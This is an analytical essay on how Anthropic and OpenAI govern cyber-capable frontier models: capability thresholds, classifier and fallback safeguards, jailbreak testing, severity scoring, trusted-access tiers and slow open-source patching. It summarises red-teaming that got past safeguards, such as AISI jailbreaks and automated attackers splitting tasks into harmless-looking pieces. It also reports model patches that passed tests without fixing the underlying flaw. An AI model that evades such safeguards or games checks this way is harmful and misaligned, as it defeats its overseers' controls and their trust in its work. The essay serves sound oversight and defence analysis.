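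The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of Mythos Preview's risks because the model was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of missing the deadline. Even if Anthropic had published the discussion on time, that would not have determined who could use the model.

The commenter describes two ways to read the restriction. A critic could say that the policy failed to stop a dangerous release and that Anthropic had to improvise. A more generous reading is that Mythos Preview posed a specific danger outside the policy's main concerns, and Anthropic dealt with it separately. Under either reading, no written cyber level had triggered the restriction, so outsiders had no such level to check when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

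### GPT-6 Astra reaches the top level

OpenAI's models moved up the cybersecurity scale quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, and Astra reached Critical about seven months later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
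|---|---|
| 7 August | Warned that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 18 August | Reported training pauses and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new security rules |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and called its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Began the release |

In its August warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. This monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

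The threshold caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson who gave both that pause and extra safety work as reasons for the late release.

The evidence for the Critical rating is strong but incomplete. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, though OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some answers in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

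OpenAI also set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser version that lacked some of the usual defences, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official version. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a new flaw and build an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

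Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether this amounts to "many" hardened critical systems is debatable, because OpenAI's own tests cover one browser and one operating system, and Irregular seems to have used a stricter standard for "hardened". Still, OpenAI treats test results as a minimum, since attackers may find better ways to use a model. Rating Astra too high would cause some delay and inconvenience, which is less serious than the risk of leaving a dangerous model with weak protection. The Critical rating was therefore reasonable even if Astra did not clearly meet the full definition.

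### Did the threshold do its job?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical rating and, on the same day, a plan to release the model "soon". On 3 September, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that selected organisations would get Astra first and paying users and developers would follow "in the coming days".

OpenAI says that a Critical rating, its top danger rating, calls for adequate safeguards, and that Astra had them. This is its response to the objection that such a rating should keep a model off the market for longer. The rating describes Astra's underlying capability, but ordinary customers would get the model with its safeguards on, and only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. Forlini reports that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme.

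OpenAI had some evidence for this answer. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, and the company added classifiers and monitoring. Four outside firms, which had more access than a customer would, looked for jailbreaks and found none that OpenAI counted as serious. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that helped with building exploits, and the company then added protections against them and kept testing.

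The answer is consistent with the written framework, which allows a Critical model to be released once its safeguards are good enough. But the rule for development was never clearly tested. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and said its safeguards were sufficient at the same time, four days after restarting its largest training run. There was therefore no public period in which it rated Astra Critical but considered its safeguards insufficient. This means a company can avoid a formal halt by finishing its safeguards before it finishes its rating. To its credit, OpenAI had paused a good deal of work in August, when a Critical rating was only a possibility.

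OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, and two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra under the 2025 definition. The 2025 text has no finished list of safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI therefore had to decide which safeguards were sufficient while preparing a particular product for sale, a situation that writing thresholds in advance is supposed to avoid.

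The threshold led OpenAI to slow down and spend heavily on security. It was much less help to outsiders judging whether the release was safe, because the system card contains only a summary of the internal report on safeguards. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate security work by defenders.

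### A restricted model as the yardstick

Companies also use relative tests, which compare a new model with one they have already assessed. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, it said the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, because Mythos Preview scored higher. Anthropic later compared general models with Mythos 5.

A relative test is sensible if the two models have similar users and safeguards, because a company that has accepted the risk of a strong model shouldn't need to start again for a weaker one. But Anthropic had accepted the risk of Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations that it chose, while anyone could buy Opus 4.7.

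Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. Among 1,000 vetted users there would probably be no such person, but among 10 million ordinary users there would be about 100. A generally released model could therefore be weaker than a restricted one on every test and still cause far more harm. A lower score than Mythos Preview shows that a model's abilities are not new to the company, but those abilities may still be unsafe to sell to everyone.

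Restricted models now matter more in deciding whether Anthropic's policy requires a new risk discussion. The April version required one if a model was significantly more capable than those in Anthropic's last Risk Report, a periodic review of its models' dangers. Under the July version, Anthropic compares a new public model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Once Anthropic has published such an analysis for a restricted Mythos model, it no longer has to publish another for a general model of similar capability.

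This has limited practical effect on cyber. The comparison covers the risks on Anthropic's list, which does not include hacking, and it only determines whether the company must publish the extra analysis. Anthropic also added new cyber safeguards to Opus 4.7, so it did not rely on the lower score alone.

OpenAI's rule on this point is better. It requires a new assessment when a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model makes the old assessment out of date. Its examples are releasing the model's files and letting customers train it further. Opening a restricted model to everyone is a similar change, since it can greatly increase the risk even if the model stays the same.

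### When a rival releases first

A company may also argue that it should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If attackers can download GLM-5.3 and strip out its safeguards, blocking the same help in a closed model prevents few attacks and may inconvenience many defenders.

OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI did not use this clause in its public case for Astra and relied instead on the strength of the safeguards.

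Anthropic gives competition a larger role. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of the policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

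The ratchet objection is that small increases can add up to a large one, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose criminals using existing tools carry out 10 major cyberattacks a year, and every company will release a model if it adds no more than two attacks a year. The first release could raise the baseline to 12, and the second could raise it to 14.

| Release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
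|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Company B's model | 12 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Company A's successor | 14 | 16 | 2 | 6 |

Every release passes the test, but attacks rise by 60%. After *n* releases there are 10 + 2*n* attacks a year, so limiting the increase from each release doesn't limit the total. Company A benefits from its earlier decision, because its first model is part of the baseline for its second. Measured from the original 10, the successor would bring the increase to six attacks, three times the amount allowed for one release.

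A defender of marginal-risk reasoning can reply that Company A does not control Company B. If B is going to release its model anyway, A's restraint prevents only A's own two attacks. That is true of a single decision, but B can say the same about A. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this excuse for publishing research.

OpenAI's conditions only partly prevent a ratchet. The ban on meaningfully increasing overall risk would help if the company measured risk from a fixed starting point, but the framework doesn't specify one. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak when the rival is careless. If a competitor blocks 40% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 95% to 50% and still meet the requirement. The requirement is even weaker if the rival's model is open-weight.

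Marginal reasoning can also enter OpenAI's decisions without this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for any release. The framework does not require a public announcement each time it does.

Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the Risk Report.

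Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. In the example, Company A would have to discuss the danger of all 16 attacks a year, not only the last two. This would make the ratchet visible, but the company could still go ahead. Anthropic only has to cover the threats on its list, so it could leave out cyberattacks.

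Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic has committed to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better than its own and would cost about the same to adopt, but it does not promise to delay a release until it has matched the safeguard.

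## How can a general release keep some capabilities restricted?

A company can sell one model in two forms, with strong safeguards for the public and weaker ones for users it has vetted. Anthropic has done this since it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI does much the same. In tests before release, Fable 5's safeguards stopped nearly all attempts to use it for hacking, though expert testers got past parts of them within days. The safeguards interrupt a lot of legitimate work, so both companies run trusted access programmes, which loosen the safeguards for users whose identity and work the company has checked.

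### From request to fallback

Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, gave the example of a college student asking Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in a software package, in Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*.

A probe, which is a simple detector that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), first screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a language model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful cyber requests. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results. According to the models' system card, Anthropic trained this second model partly on imitations of the jailbreaks that worried the company most. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents because these make large-scale abuse possible.

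If the system blocks the student's request in Anthropic's app, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the student sees a notice naming the model that replied. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive a refusal with a category of reason by default, but they can choose to have a weaker model answer automatically.

The block can come many turns into a conversation. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Much of the work Fable 5 did before the block was probably preparation, since Anthropic also found that the model made no progress on offensive tasks with its safeguards on.

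If a vetted security researcher sends the same request to Mythos 5, the model searches the package itself. Anthropic keeps both models' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to log every time a person looks at this data and not to train new models on it.

*Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give degraded answers to requests about building leading AI models, instead of the usual fallback. Two days after launch, Anthropic switched these requests to the fallback. Users may mistake a degraded answer for the best the model can do, but they can see a fallback and take their work elsewhere.

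### What Fable 5 blocks

The classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories, which Anthropic published when it brought Fable 5 back in July.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit-building, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
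| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Penetration testers routinely do high-risk work with their clients' permission. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and who authorised it, and a classifier can't reliably detect either from the wording of a request. Anthropic therefore blocks this whole category of requests for ordinary users.

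It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin means that fewer harmful requests get through. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model because it wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly. The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary gets answers only to requests that Anthropic considered unlikely to be harmful.

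The rule for finding flaws is the hardest to apply. Fable 5 may look for flaws that other models could find but not for harder ones, yet nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find before finding it. Which flaws are allowed also changes whenever a rival model improves. In July, Anthropic avoided much of this difficulty by letting everyone use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but this gave attackers the same help.

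### How strong are the safeguards?

Most tests looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one task or a few, so an attacker has to find another for each new purpose. The system card's main results are below.

| Tester | Model tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
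| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed |

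The public bug bounty, in which Anthropic paid people for successful jailbreaks, is less impressive than its size suggests. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds each on average, so many were probably quick variations on the same idea. Participants also could not automate attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block.

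The automated attacker could rewind and could break a task into harmless-looking pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its usual safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. However, Anthropic built both the attacker and the defence, and had trained its classifiers on attacks generated by automated systems, so a new kind of attack might do better.

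AISI's results suggest that this is a real concern. Another outside tester had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, using single harmful requests, and none had worked. AISI developed its own jailbreaks and was getting answers to such requests within hours.

Sustained attacks were much harder. After about two more days, AISI's method sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI was still improving the method when Anthropic released the model. AISI also warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 therefore does not show that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker.

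Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to hold indefinitely. It planned to use those days to detect the attack and repair the weakness. On 30 June, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that CAISI had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. One hacker had claimed a jailbreak soon after launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company rejected the claim. The public record is bound to be incomplete, because criminals with a working jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret.

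OpenAI's figures measure how often the model itself refuses. In cyber jailbreak tests OpenAI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

Even 8.5% would be too high if an attacker could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^20). In practice, 20 suspicious requests from one account should attract attention. OpenAI supplements the model's refusals with classifiers, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and looks for abuse across those users' conversations. How quickly the company reacts to a failed attempt may therefore matter as much as the refusal rate, though an attacker can spread attempts over many accounts.

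### Rating a jailbreak

When Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, the industry had no agreed way to say how serious it was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
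- Breadth is the number of different attacks it helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the method.

The combined score gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it for a narrow jailbreak that happened to reveal a critical flaw in widely used software.

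Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. Just before that, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be level 0.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. But it measures marginal risk, so it has the same ratchet problem as marginal-risk reasoning about releases. If an open-weight model becomes able to build a certain kind of exploit, a jailbreak that gets the same exploit from Fable 5 is rated less severe, although the exploit is as dangerous as before. A run of low scores could therefore result from strong safeguards on Fable 5 or from attackers having good alternatives.

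A jailbreak's discoverability can also change suddenly. A method known only to one trustworthy researcher scores 0 on that criterion but would get the top score if someone posted it online, so companies would need to rescore a jailbreak whenever it leaked. They would also need to agree on a scale, and it is unclear whether they will choose Anthropic's. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

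### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions across all subjects, not just hacking. Even at that rate, nearly all affected users are likely to be innocent, because serious attackers are rare. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions and catch 99% of the malicious ones. In a million sessions, the numbers would be as follows.

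| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 49,901 | 949,999 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,000 flagged sessions, 99 are malicious, or about 0.2%. If Anthropic flagged just 1% of all sessions without missing any more attackers, about 1% of the flagged sessions would be malicious. A flag on its own is therefore a poor reason to ban someone. Passing the request to a weaker model is more proportionate, because a student with a harmless question still gets an answer.

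Some of the 49,901 legitimate sessions are not classifier mistakes, because they come from penetration testers and other professionals whose work Anthropic blocks on purpose. Individual users can also be far from the average. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write marketing copy may never see a fallback, while a security engineer may see one every day.

The safeguards affect some coding tests much more than others. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests ordinary programming, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work through a computer's command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a fallback. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%, so the safeguards removed about 70% of the lead Fable 5 would otherwise have had over Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, where the model has to rebuild a program from its compiled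 file, because the classifiers block that kind of work.

The burden on legitimate users rose when Anthropic added a classifier after Amazon's report, then fell with Opus 5, which had narrower blocks. In September, Anthropic gave the more capable Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin while working on better classifiers. Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

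Astra's safeguards can also interrupt work that doesn't appear to involve security. Some of these interruptions happen because the safeguards also monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the developer interface stops.

### Anthropic's trusted access programme

Where classifiers judge the request, trusted access programmes check the person making it.

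At first Anthropic chose the organisations that could use its Mythos models. Many organisations lobbied for access in the two months after April, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), but Anthropic had no date for a formal application process. Security professionals could already apply to its Cyber Verification Program, but only for looser safeguards on weaker models. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that this let enterprise customers scan their code with the model.

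On 6 October, Anthropic opened the Mythos models to applicants and divided the programme into three tiers. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and exploit-building | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
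| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays | None |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, whose predecessor Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can therefore use the model, but only for defensive work. Anthropic used to restrict mainly who could open the model, but it now relies more on restricting what each user may do with it. In all three tiers, it still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

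Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must also provide evidence of their work. A penetration testing firm might show a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A company's internal team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

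The security requirements are meant to stop people stealing approved accounts. Defense Access requires two-step login, which from 15 December must be a type that resists fake login pages. Red Team Access adds background checks, devices controlled by the organisation and limits on outgoing network traffic. But organisations only have to attest that they have these controls, so a careless one could attest to controls that don't work properly, and Anthropic might not find out until after an account is stolen.

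By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. This can be a problem for security teams, whose prompts may contain secret code or details of unfixed flaws. Organisations that already had an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can keep it. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible customers store the data on infrastructure they control.

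### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had three levels of access in May. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the differences using a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit to check that a fix works, and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on.

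OpenAI then asked the models to use the exploit on a live website. The version for vetted defenders also refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group for authorised penetration testing, prepared the attack and ran it successfully against a test service. Since GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly a more permissive GPT-5.5, the three levels gave users very different access to roughly the same underlying skill.

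Even for users with trusted access, OpenAI continued to block theft of login details, the spread of malware and attacks on other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber can't easily determine whether a customer owns the website it is attacking, so OpenAI relied on monitoring, stronger verification and limits on approved uses. From June it also required individuals with access to the most permissive models to turn on extra account security.

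OpenAI planned to open advanced cyber work with Astra to users beyond the first testers through Daybreak Blue, its access level for defensive security. A delay in vetting would hold up defenders' security work but not the general release.

### Who is left out?

People on Anthropic's free plan can't join its programme, and individuals can't get permission to build exploits, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs two testers with offensive security certificates, evidence of recent work and a business registration at least a year old, so a talented new company could be rejected for its age alone.

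An applicant's nationality and customers can also affect its access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. It reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, which could make that tier harder to reach for a foreign electricity company than for an American one.

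A security firm approved to use the model on its own systems needs separate permission to use it for clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff must operate the model and check the results before the client sees them. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. These rules prevent approved firms from reselling unrestricted access, but they also delay help for the hospitals and small businesses that buy security from others.

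Most of these rules have a clear purpose, but together they favour large, established organisations in countries on good terms with the United States. Attackers can use GLM-5.3 without approval. Defenders who fail the checks can use it too, but then they are no better equipped than the attackers.

### What a safeguard failure would expose

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would give an attacker roughly the same capabilities as a Mythos 5 user. In April, members of the public could not have gained Mythos Preview's capabilities this way because they had no authorised access to it.

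For this to happen, an attacker must get past the model's own training, the probe and the second classifier, and then do enough damage before Anthropic notices the pattern and closes the account. Anthropic can also fix a weakness for every user at once. After Amazon's report, it had a new classifier ready in less than three weeks. But the attacker would still have any exploit the model had already written.

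Criminals could also reach restricted capabilities by taking over trusted users' accounts. Suppose 200 organisations fill all 75 of their Red Team places, for a total of 15,000 users. If criminals took over 1 account in 1,000 each year, they would gain 15 accounts a year with permission to build exploits. They wouldn't need a jailbreak, although monitoring might catch them. Vetting did not prevent the April intrusion into Mythos Preview that Bloomberg reported.

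Fallback needs a weaker model to fall back to. In June, Anthropic's general rule was to use its most recent Opus model, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* shows that blocked biology requests were going to Opus 5 by August. If Anthropic applied the same rule to hacking, a blocked request could now go to Opus 5.5, which, with its safeguards off, matched Mythos 5.1 on hacking tests. The protection would then come entirely from Opus 5.5's own safeguards. To keep a difference in skill, Anthropic has to send such requests to an older model or keep hacking skill out of a new one.

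All these protections also depend on Anthropic keeping control of the model's weights. The system card says that a sophisticated, well-funded state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing this. The same weights also contain the hacking skill, and a thief could run them without the classifiers, the fallback or the identity checks.

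## Does early access give defenders enough time?

Early access gave some defenders enough time in 2026, mainly companies that repair their own software and send updates to users automatically. For most other software, the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were not enough. By November, open-source maintainers had released fixes for about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Organisations typically take about three more months to install a fix.

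### What the delay is for

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner described the purpose of such a delay in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first company to reach a new capability spends a great deal on it, but the cost then falls until many others can afford it. Toner argues that governments can't hold back this spread for long, and that they should treat the time before the capability becomes common as an "adaptation buffer" in which society prepares for it.

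*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes giving defenders better access than attackers in the meantime, an approach it calls differential access. A developer would promote low-risk tools widely, vet the users of riskier ones, and by default limit the most dangerous capabilities to selected defenders. Project Glasswing began close to the strictest option but has been closer to the middle one since October, when Anthropic let security teams apply for different tiers of access.

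In both proposals, the value of the delay depends on what defenders finish before it ends. For software, that mostly means installed fixes.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Suppose Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a library that reads image files. Someone has to check that the flaw is real and report it privately to the library's maintainer, who writes a fix and releases a new version. Companies that built the library into their products then have to ship their own updates, and users remain exposed until they install them.

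| Step | What AI can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Search large amounts of code in days | Deciding which systems matter most |
| Confirm it | Build an exploit that proves the flaw is real | Reproducing it and judging how serious it is |
| Report it | Draft the report | Maintainers can handle only so many |
| Write a fix | Draft the patch | Checking that it removes the cause and breaks nothing |
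| Ship it | Help with testing | Release schedules and products that contain the code |
| Install it | Help plan and test updates | Downtime, approval and users who put off updates |

AI has sped up the first step most. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), one analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in twelve days. The firm estimates that a larger team would have needed several months without the model.

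Checking possible flaws is much slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reported that the company had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks. That is probably too low. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported, and the average leaves out the unpatched ones, which include the slowest cases.

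AI can also draft the patch, though not always well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six complex, high-impact flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. Their patches often blocked only some of the known exploits, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

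Six difficult flaws are weak evidence about easy ones. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the older Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code and not having to wait for volunteers. Some of those patches may have had the defects that Mierczuk and colleagues describe.

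Disclosure deadlines also allow more time than the preview lasted. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. If Mythos Preview found a flaw on 7 April, the maintainer could have until 6 July to fix it, 27 days after Fable 5 came out.

### Members, money and what the partners found

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with eleven partners. Three are large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), three make devices or chips (NVIDIA, Apple and Broadcom), and three sell network or security products (Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had used the model for several weeks by 7 April, so their head start was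 longer than 63 days.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were better represented in this group. But the new members had at most a week before Fable 5's release, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Besides up to $100 million in credits, Anthropic donated $4 million: $2.5 million to the open-source security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners could use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, but credits don't pay volunteer maintainers for time spent reading reports. In August, more than two months after the preview period ended, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced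 an additional $35 million fund for open-source security.

In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

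By October the total was far higher. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from partners between April and July, and 5,500 more from Anthropic's scanning of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical.

The partners' figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if the partners who answered were the ones who had found the most. More importantly, Reuters gives no number for fixes, so the largest figure from Project Glasswing counts what defenders found without showing how much safer they became.

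### What happened to the open-source reports

Outsiders can follow the work on open-source software more closely, because Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger that lists each finding it has reported or plans to report. The May figures below come from the dashboard, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The one exception is the number of possible flaws, which comes from Anthropic's May update. Later figures are from Anthropic (2026).

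| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. The share of flaws with a patch has since doubled, but the backlog has also grown. In the 164 days between the two dates, the number of reports rose by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those reports are false alarms or describe flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so the real backlog is smaller.

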